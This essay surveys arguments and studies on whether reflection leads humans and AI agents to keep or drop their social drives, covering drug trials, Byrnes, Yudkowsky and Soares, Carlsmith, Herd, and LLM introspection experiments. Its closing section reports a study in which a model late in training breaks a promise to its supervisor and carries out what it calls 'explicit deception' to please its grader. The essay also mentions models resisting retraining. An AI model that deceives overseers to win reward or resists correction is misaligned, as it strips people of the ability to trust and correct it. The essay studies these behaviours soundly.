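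Byrnes thinks human compassion avoids part of the problem by pausing some of the learning. In one of his thought experiments, a supernatural being offers to get his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. Ordinary training might be expected to wear this reaction away, since absent victims never harm him. He thinks it persists because the part of the brain that learns to recognise other people updates only when somebody is physically there. The rest of the time it still triggers compassion but learns nothing, so people don't gradually learn that absent friends don't matter.

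A reader commenting on the essay objects that, for most of history, people lived alongside slaves and watched them suffer without much compassion. If so, the pause may preserve whatever sympathy a person has learned without extending it very far. It can also preserve reactions the person would be glad to lose. Someone terrified of spiders may meet thousands of harmless ones without becoming less afraid, and may need carefully planned exposure therapy to unlearn the fear.

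### Taking a drug to want less

People can now weaken some of their drives fairly effectively. Semaglutide, a weekly injection that doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, reduces appetite. *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation* is a small study of people who had recently started semaglutide or the similar drug tirzepatide. In three months, their ratings of how hard it was to resist hunger between meals fell from 5.9 to 3.1. The study had no placebo group, so patients' expectations may explain some of the fall.

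Semaglutide also seems to reduce the desire for alcohol. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of 108 people in Copenhagen who had obesity and a drinking problem and were seeking help to drink less. All were offered therapy. For 26 weeks, half also received semaglutide and half received salt water injections. They wore blindfolds and listened to music through headphones during the injections so that they couldn't identify semaglutide by the click of its pen.

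At the start, both groups drank heavily on about 17 days in 30. By the end, the share of heavy drinking days had fallen by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide, to roughly 5 days in 30, and by 26.4 points with placebo, to roughly 9. After adjustment for how much people drank at the start, the difference was 13.7 points (p = 0.0015). On a craving scale from 0 to 30, scores fell by 9.2 with semaglutide and 6.1 with placebo. People who received only therapy and a salt water placebo also improved a good deal, and semaglutide added to that improvement.

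The drug may not have worked only by reducing craving. Nausea affected 57 per cent of the semaglutide group and 7 per cent of the placebo group. Some people may have drunk less because they felt sick, and some probably guessed which injection they were getting. A blood marker of drinking fell in the semaglutide group but not in the placebo group, so the improvement was not limited to what people reported.

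A drinker who takes a drug to weaken her craving looks like a realistic agent modifying itself, because she doesn't always do what she judges best. She cares about her children and her job but often gives in to the craving, so suppose her life is worth 0.6 a step by her present standards. If a weaker craving would raise that to 0.8 by the same standards, taking the drug is worth 8 and carrying on is worth 6, with γ still at 0.9. A perfect planner with the same goals would gain nothing from the drug, because it would never have given in. For an agent that makes mistakes, altering a drive can be a sensible way to pursue its other goals, but the guarantee that such changes are harmless does not cover this kind of agent.

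Semaglutide can reduce a drinker's craving even if he doesn't disapprove of it. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave low doses or a placebo to 48 people who were not trying to cut down. Over nine weeks, craving fell more in those who received semaglutide. They also drank less on drinking days, though they had about as many drinking days as before. So semaglutide might also reduce the craving of Frankfurt's willing addict, but he would have no reason of his own to ask for the drug.

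When people stop taking semaglutide, their appetite seems to come back. *Weight Regain After Liraglutide, Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Interruption* describes a trial in which patients lost 10.6 per cent of their weight in 20 weeks on the drug. The researchers then switched some of them to a placebo without telling them. Over the next 48 weeks, those who stayed on the drug lost another 7.9 per cent, while those on the placebo gained 6.9 per cent. Both groups were supposed to be eating less and exercising for 150 minutes a week. *Weight Reduction with GLP-1 Agonists and Paths for Discontinuation* takes the regain as a sign that the drug had been holding back an urge to overeat.

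West, Scragg and colleagues (2026), in *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management*, found the same pattern across 37 studies with 9,341 participants. People on the newer drugs had lost 14.7 kg on average. They were projected to regain 9.9 kg in the first year after stopping and to return to their original weight after about a year and a half, according to Pharmacy Times' *Weight Management Medication Cessation Leads to Weight Regain, Reversal of Cardiometabolic Benefits* (2026). These projections run beyond the period in which researchers followed the patients.

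Nobody knows whether the same happens with drinking. Klausen and colleagues collected no drinking data after treatment ended, and Singh and Das (2026) note in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* that no randomised trial has shown a benefit that lasts after people stop taking the drug.

Since the effect wears off, a patient has to decide each week whether to keep weakening the drive. If she stops, her old appetite returns, and she can reconsider the decision while she has it. An agent that deleted a term from its reward function might decide only once. As training weakened the desires that the term had supported, the agent would have less and less reason to restore it.

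## Would reflecting on its values lead an agent to discard its social drives or to protect them?

According to the theorems on self-modification, an agent that foresees the effects of rewriting itself, and judges them by its present goals, will keep those goals. The theorems assume that the agent knows what its goals are, and people often don't. A woman who has sent her brother money every month for twenty years may wonder whether she does it out of love, out of habit, or because of what their mother would say. Her answer may determine whether she keeps sending the money, even though none of her drives has changed.

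A brain-like AGI with a sympathy drive could ask whether to keep its concern for people. It might conclude that nothing matters to it more, or that the concern is a leftover from its training. Nobody has such a machine to observe, so people who disagree about this argue from theory and from how reflection affects humans.

### Judging one's preferences by one's preferences

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect reflection to make it harder to keep an AI to the goals its makers intended. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the hope that a clever AI will notice and repair the flaws in its goals. They argue that the AI could fully understand what its makers wanted and still not want it, and that it can decide how it ought to change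 only by using the preferences it already has.

One argument uses humans as an example. Many people know that humans evolved to spread their genes, but hardly any conclude that they should spend their lives donating sperm or eggs. Most would rather love a few children. Evolution didn't make us care about our genes above everything else, or make us want to.

An AI would repair some of its flaws. If it kept making confident but wrong predictions about biology experiments, it would want to improve, because good predictions help with almost any goal. But if it wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it would see on reflection that this preference leads to more enormous cheesecakes, which by its own standards is a reason to keep the preference. Yudkowsky and Soares think asking why it never gets bored is like asking a father why he has never got over loving the memory of the day his daughter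 was born.

If the agent wants people to be well instead of wanting cheesecakes, the same reasoning protects its concern for people, so it is not by itself an argument against social drives. Yudkowsky and Soares need further claims to predict that kindness will disappear, and they offer two.

A young AI's values might depend on which thoughts it happened to have early on, because small differences grow. Some people trace their adult outlook to a particular thought on a particular day when they were five, six or seven. They doubt that the same thought would have come to them later that week, or had the same effect, if something had prevented it the first time.

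To see what this claim requires, imagine two agents that give kindness 51 and 49 per cent of the weight in their decisions. If each round of reflection doubles an agent's distance from an even split, after five rounds they give it 82 and 18 per cent and have little in common. If each round halves the distance, they become nearly identical. Reflection could do either, and a few adults' memories of early childhood can't show which is more common, especially since people whose childhood thoughts led nowhere have nothing to report. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention people who once saw no reason to care about slaves from outside their own tribe and later came to think that slavery mattered, as an example of how messily human values change. But a great many people made that change in the same direction, which suggests that something they shared led them to it.

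### Is sympathy a shortcut?

The other claim is that an AI may remove a drive it doesn't like and replace it with calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument about curiosity, which they regard as a rough substitute for working out what a piece of information is worth.

For example, an agent might have a well that gives 5 litres a day. A second, untried well gives 10 litres with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise nothing, an average of 4. Without testing the second well, the agent would stay with the first. If it could test the second before choosing, it could expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 litres. The test therefore adds 2 litres on average, so the agent should make the trip if it uses less than that. An agent with a fixed bonus for anything new may go even when the trip uses 3 litres. An agent that can do this calculation gets more water without the bonus, and has no reason to keep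 the bonus unless it has come to enjoy exploring.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might remove both its curiosity and its kindness, but they don't extend their argument about curiosity to kindness. To do so, they would have to say what further aim sympathy is a shortcut to.

An agent might help others only to get favours in return. Suppose helping a partner takes 3 units of the agent's resources, and the partner gives back 10 units half the time. Helping then returns 5 units on average, so the agent could delete its sympathy, calculate this and go on helping. If it became so powerful that others could rarely do anything for it, the chance of a return might fall to 10%. Helping would then return 1 unit on average, and the agent would stop. A simulation in which partners could always return favours would not distinguish this agent from one that cared about them.

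But sympathy may have evolved because it won people allies, even if they don't value it for that reason. Someone who learns of this theory doesn't usually decide that allies were all she ever wanted from her friends. An agent needn't share the reason its drives exist. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about genes.

Sympathy might also be a shortcut to what it seems to be about, other people's welfare, but it is a poor guide to that. It makes a father want to let go of his daughter's arm when he is holding it still for a vaccination, and it barely responds to a famine abroad. An agent that had come to want people to do well might decide to remove its sympathy and consider how many people are affected instead. It would have discarded its social drive and, at least for a while, become more useful to others.

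In a brain-like agent, though, the wish would probably fade with further training once the drive was gone. An agent that understood this would keep the drive, crude as it is, or find another way to protect the wish. Curiosity doesn't have this problem, because wanting almost anything gives an agent a reason to find things out.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how people come to value means for their own sake, which counts against their prediction here. Someone who has driven the same road to the shop a hundred times may grow fond of the road and miss it after moving away. If Byrnes is right about how reward creates desires, a brain-like AGI ought to form attachments in the same way. After years of being rewarded for kindness, it might be attached to being kind and less willing to reduce its motives to a sum.

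### Where do desires about desires come from?

Frankfurt described second-order desires but said little about their source. Byrnes proposes a source in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). He starts from the idea that wanting something mainly makes a person more likely to get it. An agent that wants to cure cancer can see that this desire makes a cure more likely, so it also wants to keep the desire. If an agent judged its desires only by their results, its second-order desires would match its ordinary ones.

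People, by contrast, may dislike homework and wish they enjoyed it. Byrnes attributes most such wishes to Approval Reward. Our friends can't see our desires, but our reward circuitry has access to our thoughts and rewards us for desires that our friends and idols would admire if they could see them.

An agent's opinion of its own sympathy would then have two parts, the value of what the sympathy leads to and the value of how it would look to those the agent admires. With invented numbers, three agents that feel equally strong sympathy might judge it like this:

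| Agent | Results of the sympathy | How it would look | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no approval drive | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Admires gentle people | +1 | +4 | +5 |
| Admires ruthless people | +1 | –4 | –3 |

The third agent would be glad to lose its sympathy, although it feels exactly what the second agent feels. If Byrnes is right, programmers who choose an agent's drives also choose, in part, how the agent will judge those drives. They might even choose whom it admires. In the *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he suggests that software which recognises particular people on video could determine whose approval matters to the agent.

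Byrnes therefore predicts that an AGI with no approval drive would change little by reflecting, except that it would pursue its existing desires more effectively. An AGI with an approval drive should change as much as people do, and perhaps more, since it would have more ways to alter itself. Even an AGI without the drive could behave very differently after reflection. If it wanted only to see people feel good, it might begin by telling jokes and end by putting everybody on a drug drip, even though what it wanted had not changed.

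The theory probably gives approval too large a role. A smoker who wants to see her grandchildren grow up has an ordinary reason to wish her craving away, whatever her friends think of it. Byrnes says only that second-order desires come mostly from approval, and he recognises that an agent without an approval drive could be torn between two ordinary desires, though he doubts that it would struggle against itself as people do. People with little or no approval drive would make a good test of the theory. Byrnes at first had no answer when a reader asked what sociopaths want to want, but he added in May 2026 that their case makes sense in his model.

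Another reader described a way for reflection to get around the approval drive. This person had been, in their own words, pathologically selfless, and had replaced the imagined judge of their conduct with a fictional character of their choosing. Afterwards they felt proud of selfish acts, and the deaths of people they loved hardly affected them. They called the result a mess. In this anonymous account, which nobody can check, the person kept their approval drive but changed whose approval they imagined. An AGI able to inspect its own workings might do the same more thoroughly. Byrnes shares the concern, and has no proof that an approval drive would either work or fail in an AGI.

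### Pride and foresight

Byrnes hopes that approval can lead to something steadier than a wish for praise. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), his example is someone whose role models celebrate honesty and who comes to take pride in being an honest person. In the *Notes*, he writes an argument between an optimist and a pessimist about whether such pride would last in a powerful agent.

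The pessimist thinks that decent behaviour rests on the chance, however small, of getting caught, which a powerful AGI could rule out. The optimist replies by examining Byrnes's own fear of being found out. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, but he happily contradicts people in public when he is sure he is right, even though he knows it annoys them. If he mainly feared disapproval, he would dread contradicting people more than being caught in such a lie. He can't bear to fail at being honest and correct, which is how he likes to think of himself.

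The pessimist answers that this kind of pride has to be renewed, because people's behavior deteriorates when they live without company or hold unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great though not absolute power in Singapore for thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One statesman is weak evidence, and he had to answer to cabinet colleagues and voters. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designers set things up the right way.

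The optimist and the pessimist also disagree about what happens when an agent has both pride and a goal for the world. Suppose it wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible and also takes pride in following society's norms. The pessimist fears that over many years it will nudge the norms towards a world of drugged bliss, without breaking any of them and perhaps without quite noticing what it is doing. The optimist replies that an agent with foresight would notice, and that its respect for people would lead it to object. On this view, a single powerful AGI could plan, unlike human culture, which drifts because nobody is in charge of it.

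The pessimist then accuses the optimist of contradiction. Pride is supposed to make the agent safe because it concerns how the agent acts now and doesn't drive it towards some distant result, but the agent would have to care about a distant result to stop the slow drift. The optimist suggests that a person can care about the whole story of her life, including what becomes of the world because of her. Byrnes ends up thinking that the problem can be solved in principle, but that the agent might still get the balance wrong.

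The pessimist's case is stronger than Byrnes allows. In *6 reasons*, Byrnes writes that approval creates no particular pressure to preserve one's desires, because people whose friends admire personal growth are happy to change. He lists some exceptions: a wish to impress real people in the future gives an agent a reason to stay as it is, and people tend to admire those who share their values, which makes those values slightly harder to change. But in the *Notes*, he relies on the AGI using foresight to preserve what it cares about. If pride gives the agent little reason to preserve it, the agent would have to protect it for the sake of its other aims, which the pessimist expects to wear it down.

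Pride might also depend on a mistake. Byrnes thinks some of it begins with enjoyment. For example, Bob loves wine, warms to other people who love it, and ends up proud of being a connoisseur. Byrnes used to explain part of this by people's tendency to assume that others share their tastes. An intelligent agent would soon learn that others don't, and its pride might then collapse. He now suspects that thoughts about one's own pleasure interfere with thoughts about other people's. This involves no false belief, so the pride could survive any amount of learning. He isn't sure, but he considers the question important because he hopes to produce an honest AGI by the same route, starting from a dislike of being confused.

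### The value drift dilemma

Foresight matters most in what Byrnes calls the value drift dilemma. Locking in some of an AGI's values makes it brittle, while leaving them open makes it unpredictable. For a long time he rejected every plan for one of these reasons. Then he noticed that people would face the same choice even if AGI were impossible, since nobody can predict what their descendants will value.

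He now thinks designers should mostly leave the values open, as humanity does, and trust the AGI to protect what matters to it. He would also like the first AGIs to give advice instead of acting on their own, which would delay some of the upheaval until they had thought about it.

Advice doesn't keep an AGI from doing philosophy, however, and Byrnes thinks philosophy by itself could shift the AGI's concepts. He quotes Wei Dai, who has written about such shifts in people. Dai thinks losing faith in God is a mild case, because the world still contains oneself, other people and lifeless matter. Coming to believe in nothing except microscopic particles is a much bigger change. An agent that cared about "other people" would then have to decide what, if anything, the phrase refers to.

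Human experience is fairly reassuring about whether social drives survive reflection. Physicists believe that their children consist of particles, and they still worry about them, because their drives respond to faces and voices as well as to theories. Reflection has more effect where sympathy is weaker. Byrnes mentions people who thought of bees as little machines until they read a blog post or their friends began to care about bees, and he says people also change in the other direction. An AGI might have no body, children or home life, so nobody can say whether its concern for humanity would be as stable as a physicist's love for his daughter or as changeable as people's concern for bees.

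Foresight is especially poor protection against being changed by arguments. A man who refuses a drug that would make him content knows what it would do to him, but someone deciding whether to read a book of philosophy doesn't know what it will persuade her of. If she could already follow its reasoning to the end, she wouldn't need to read it. A software agent could let a copy of itself read the book first and see how the copy changed, but it would still have to decide whether the copy had been corrupted or had learned something.

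A reader of the *Notes* proposes that an AI should predict where a series of changes to itself would end, and refuse any series that ended in torture. It shouldn't guard every accidental preference, so it would also need decent values to start with and some willingness to defer to people. Byrnes's hunch that his plans would be reflectively stable needs an account like this. So far he has given a reason why an AGI would try to keep its values, but much less evidence that it would succeed.

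### How close to ours do the values have to be?

A reflective agent might end up with values slightly different from ours, and it matters whether that would be a disaster. In a talk in December 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, traced the fear of such small differences to an old picture of an AI that takes over the universe and remakes it. Such an AI would pursue its values so hard that any error in them could ruin everything. He accepts this, but he would not want a human in that position either. He thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions safely, which is a less demanding goal.

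Carlsmith argues this in the essay behind the talk by imagining two AIs. One cares about honesty. The other cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout its training. The second AI is a bit alien and will act differently from an honest AI in some strange situation, but the difference need not appear in the situations that matter or be catastrophic. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, would also disagree about some far-fetched cases, but someone who trusts Sally need not expect Bob to betray them.

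Carlsmith thinks small errors do less damage in some motives than in others. A program with a slightly odd idea of cats can still sort photographs of cats quite well, but the oddity would matter far more if the program had to produce the most cat-like image possible. Honesty usually works like the sorting task, because an honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds. A wish to make the future as good as possible is more like the image-making task. Carlsmith grants that a slightly wrong value of that sort could be ruinous if a very powerful AI pursued it, but he says nobody has given a comparable argument about motives that only rule actions out. He adds that the usual arguments for the danger of small errors would also apply to differences between people.

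This is more reassuring about pride than about sympathy. Pride in being honest can rule out lying, but Byrnes's Sympathy Reward makes an agent want a result, people feeling good, and the agent can always get more of that. If the agent refined its idea of "feeling good" by reflection, a small mistake could lead it to do a great deal of harm, unless its other motives held it back.

An agent whose motive only rules out certain actions may not protect that motive. In Carlsmith's description, an agent with a rule against lying won't lie today even to prevent itself from telling five lies next week, because it considers only whether the present action is a lie, not how many lies it will tell in total. If somebody offers to rewrite the agent without the rule, the rule allows it to accept, since accepting isn't a lie. If honesty has been getting in the way of its other goals, the agent has a reason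 to accept. Carlsmith counts such loopholes among the problems that designers have to solve, for instance by also telling the AI not to create successors that ignore its instructions. He also worries that an AI which learned a deeper theory of the world might find that its concept of lying no longer applied in the same way.

He also doesn't want an AI to defend its values at any cost. One model he likes is the conscientious objector, an AI that refuses to take part in something abhorrent but doesn't resist when people try to retrain it or switch it off. By that standard, an AGI that fought to keep its sympathy would have failed, even if that sympathy was exactly what its makers intended.

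AIs still need to reflect on their values. Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AIs will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them. Someone has to decide what counts as honesty or harm in new circumstances, and often it will be the AI.

### An assistant that asks why it assists

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, thinks an AI would reach these questions simply by doing its job well. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), he writes about general AI built from language models, which may have no innate drives. He imagines a kind and capable assistant sorting product reviews. When it finishes, it asks itself why it was sorting them and remembers that it wanted to judge the product because a user had asked it to. It might then hand over the results, or it might ask why it does what users ask.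 Any agent on a long task has to keep tracing its steps back to their purpose, and Herd sees no clear point at which it would always stop.

The assistant would find that its top-level goals are vague. Its makers have trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest, to finish its tasks and to reason, but they have never said exactly how these fit together. It could decide that its purpose is what its makers meant by those words, or that being harmless means forcing people to be safe. Herd adds that reasoning leads an agent to consider situations that its training never covered. Just as a man asked for five dollars may consider what he would do the next hundred times he is asked, a powerful AI has reason to consider how its values would apply if it ran the world.

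Herd asks whether the intended reading of an AI's training is more likely than all the other plausible readings combined, not all the goals an AI could possibly have. If the intended reading were five times as likely as each of eight alternatives, its probability would be 5/13, or about 38 per cent. Herd gives no figures, but he says he doesn't like the result of his own rough count.

Herd is much less worried about people. A kind ten-year-old seldom becomes a sadist by twenty, even though she will have thought a good deal about her values by then. Herd thinks this is because the brain mechanisms behind empathy and social reward keep working while she learns and reasons. A language model has no equivalent, so it is freer to reason its way to a new view of its purpose. This gives some support to Byrnes's approach, because a brain-like AGI with social drives would have what Herd finds missing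 in language models.

### What the outcome depends on

If an agent regards its concern for people as a means to something else, reflection can lead it to replace that concern with calculation. Valuing the concern for its own sake may not be enough to protect it, because the agent will want other things too. Byrnes considers an agent that has two desires and could satisfy one better by getting rid of the other. He tentatively thinks that it would usually keep both, and that this is more likely if each desire matters less the more it has already been satisfied.

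Suppose an agent values both mathematics and helping people for their own sake. It has ten hours, and in each hour it can produce either 2 units of mathematics or 1 unit of help. If it scores plans by adding up the units, it spends all ten hours on mathematics and scores 20, compared with 15 for an even split. It helps nobody, although it still values helping, and this way of scoring doesn't lead it to protect that value. If it adds the logarithms of the two amounts instead, its best plan is an even split, which produces 10 units of mathematics and 5 of help. It would also refuse to delete its concern for people, because its score would fall without limit as the amount of help approached zero.

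Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent judges its drives by whatever preferences it has. Byrnes says that in people these are largely preferences about how they would look to those they admire. Both claims can be true, but they lead to different expectations. If Byrnes is right, agents with the same sympathy should diverge on reflection when they admire different people and stay fairly close when they admire the same ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect even near-identical agents to diverge, because each happened to have different thoughts first.

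How far they drift also depends on whether the drives keep training them. Herd thinks an agent might stop this. Once it saw that its goals competed, and that a future version of itself might drop some of them, it would have a reason to rank them and fix the ranking. He compares this to a liquid turning solid. He used to hope that an AI would fix its ranking early, while it still had the goals its makers gave it. He now expects that it would first ask which goals were really the most important, then lock in its answer.

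Continued training can pull agents' values back together after reflection has moved them apart. Under a simple learning rule, each rewarded experience moves a learned value a tenth of the way towards the reward, so the difference between two agents that get the same reward shrinks by a tenth each time. Suppose that every round of reflection doubles the difference. With seven rewarded experiences between rounds, the difference changes by a factor of 2 × 0.9⁷ = 0.96, so it slowly shrinks. With six, the factor is 2 × 0.9⁶ = 1.06, and it grows. These numbers are invented, but the comparison suggests why speed of thought matters. People reflect now and then, and see one another every day. An AGI that thought a hundred times faster than we do might go through many rounds of reflection between conversations with humans. More frequent reward would keep its values closer to the reward function, including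 anything the programmers got wrong in it.

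## Do language-model agents already reason about their own motives?

The simulated agents that could not reflect on their drives were small reinforcement-learning programs, most of them moving around grids. A language model can produce what looks like reflection. If a user asks why it gave a certain answer, it can describe its motives and add that it disapproves of them. Such a model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human-written text. Its developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores its answers.

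What a model says about its motives is weak evidence by itself that it reasons about them, because its training text is full of people explaining themselves. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model which reports being uncertain may only be repeating what people write in similar situations. Similarly, someone who had memorised a leaflet about nicotine could describe a craving without ever having had one. Researchers therefore need to compare a model's account of itself with something they can measure or change.

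Language models have no hunger and no built-in sympathy, so their closest equivalent to the smoker's craving is a tendency they acquired in training.

### Describing a trained tendency

Jan Betley and colleagues had earlier given models new habits by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. The models could then describe these habits, although the examples never named them. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used the same kinds of habit to see how little training a model needs before it can describe them. They trained one model to prefer gambles to smaller but certain rewards, and another to write code with security holes. They trained others to play a game in which the player has to get somebody to say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring", without saying it first.

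The researchers then asked questions such as how the model would rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. They classed as self-aware every answer from the gambling model, 85 per cent of answers about insecure code, and 66 and 56 per cent of answers in the two word games. These models had received about the smallest adjustment possible, to a single layer of the network. Adding one fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity worked just as well. But the gambling pattern was little use for code, and the code pattern was little use for gambling, so each model had learned about one habit without learning about itself in general.

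Alternatively, the models may not have observed their habits. A pattern that makes a model more likely to choose risky options might also make it more likely to use the word "risky" when it describes itself. The description would then be correct only because it has the same cause as the choices.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions. Such training can make a model toxic in general. These versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original did, and as more harmful than versions repaired by further training did. The self-ratings followed a change that nobody had described to the models. But a model that has taken on the role of a villain would probably describe itself as one without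 having examined its conduct.

Training can also change behaviour while making it harder for the model to report the change. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes fine-tuning that raised a model's compliance with rules about avoiding certain ingredients from 4 to 90 per cent, while its score for stating the rules fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model still had some access to the rules, because its own reports matched what it avoided better than a classifier that read its internal activity. But when asked to list its rules, it did poorly at naming what was driving its behaviour, like a smoker on a long flight who is irritable from craving and blames the seat.

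### Predicting its own behaviour

The smoker's knowledge is useful to her because she can predict how the craving will affect her on Friday. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can make such predictions about themselves. They measured how twelve models and model variants behaved on nine public tests, for example how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Each model then predicted its own rate in different conditions, such as different school subjects. The researchers scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

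| What the model receives | Predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| Its own record in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 when another model reads the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

Models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Averaging what other models had done, without consulting the model itself, gave a correlation of 0.53 with its behaviour. The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. Asking models about themselves did reliably make their answers more flattering. They put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15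 percentage points below the rates they gave for a generic agent.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a more favourable result. Models were trained to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions, and each did this better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. The model may have been running the hypothetical question through itself and reporting the result. This would give it an advantage over an outside observer, but it may not help much with long tasks, because imagining a task doesn't reproduce the effects of being partway through it. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model on its own record could improve its predictions of one behaviour. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it used to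 behave.

A model may not need private knowledge of itself to plan around a tendency. A smoker trying to quit who reads that most people relapse when they drink can stay out of the pub, provided she thinks the warning applies to her. Language models evidently know a fair amount about how AI assistants go wrong, but their bias toward flattering views of themselves suggests they would be slow to apply that knowledge to themselves.

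### Noticing a thought from the inside

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, tests whether a model notices changes to its internal activity. Lindsey first recorded the model's activity when a prompt asked it about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that represents bread. He then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to report a thought and identify it correctly before the word appeared in its answer, because otherwise it could have inferred the thought from its own text.

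Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded in about 20 per cent of injection trials at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported one. The models usually failed to detect a weak pattern, and a very strong one took over the answer. In one trial where the injected word was "ocean", the model denied detecting any thought and then said that the ocean was calm.

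Another experiment comes closer to motives by testing how a model judges its own intentions. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and the model said it was an accident. When he also injected the model's internal pattern for bread just before that point, the model accepted the word as what it had meant. So the model uses some trace of its earlier internal state to decide what it had intended. Anyone who can alter that trace can therefore give the model a false belief about its intentions.

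Models have some control over these states too. When Lindsey told them to write a sentence without thinking about aquariums, the pattern for aquariums was weaker than when he told them to think about aquariums, but still stronger than normal. Similarly, Wegner's volunteers had trouble not thinking about a white bear when told not to.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that these models may be detecting only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's trials, an injected thought and an unusual state always occurred together. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt's wording pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its internal activity directly. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even after being told how the two cases differ. Singh and colleagues could not test Opus 4.1, which might have done better. Lederman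 and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's detection experiment on large open models. These models could often tell that something was odd but could not reliably tell what it was.

Some simpler tests have given negative evidence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge their "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than that of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the results on privileged access mixed.

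Even a perfect score on Lindsey's test would not show that a model knows its own drives. A thought about bread is present at one moment, whereas a drive affects choices in many situations. A person can know exactly what she is thinking about and not know that she does most things for her mother's approval.

### Acting on beliefs about reward

Evidence about behaviour is stronger. A model might do what users want because it aims to help them or because it expects the grader to reward it. As long as the grader rewards helping, nobody can tell these motives apart by watching the model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

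The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and style guides. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which graders prefer one style of Python code and users prefer the opposite style, and a second copy on documents that reverse the two. If *f* is one of the styles and R is the share of answers that use it, the basic measure is

R(grader wants *f*, users don't) – R(users want *f*, grader doesn't)

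A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to say that the grader and the other authority want different things, because in a pilot that described only one authority's wishes, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leaders must want it too, and adopted it. The method uses documents instead of instructions in the prompt partly because a capable model may recognise an instruction as a test.

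To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method mostly identified whom each model was trying to please, although the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents set users against leaders instead, the difference between how often the model sided with each changed comparatively little.

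In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise this often:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
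|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model breaks the promise in 87% of trials under one belief and 9% under the other, so the belief multiplies the odds of breaking it by about 68 (87/13 divided by 9/91). Early in training, the belief only doubles the odds. The two late copies had the same reinforcement learning and differed only in what they had read about the grader. This effect would not appear in a simulation of agents that can't represent their source of reward, however the programmer varied the reward function.

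This shows a model acting on beliefs about what is rewarded, which is different from having an opinion about whether to want the reward. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues picked as an illustration, the late model recalls that the leaders treat any broken commitment as a failure. It then considers how the grader would mark the task, describes its own plan as "explicit deception", and carries it out. The model could be like the unwilling addict, who hates what he is about to do, or like a wanton who has only described the act correctly. The method also leaves open whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Some models have acted to preserve their values when told of plans to retrain them, which at least fits the second possibility.

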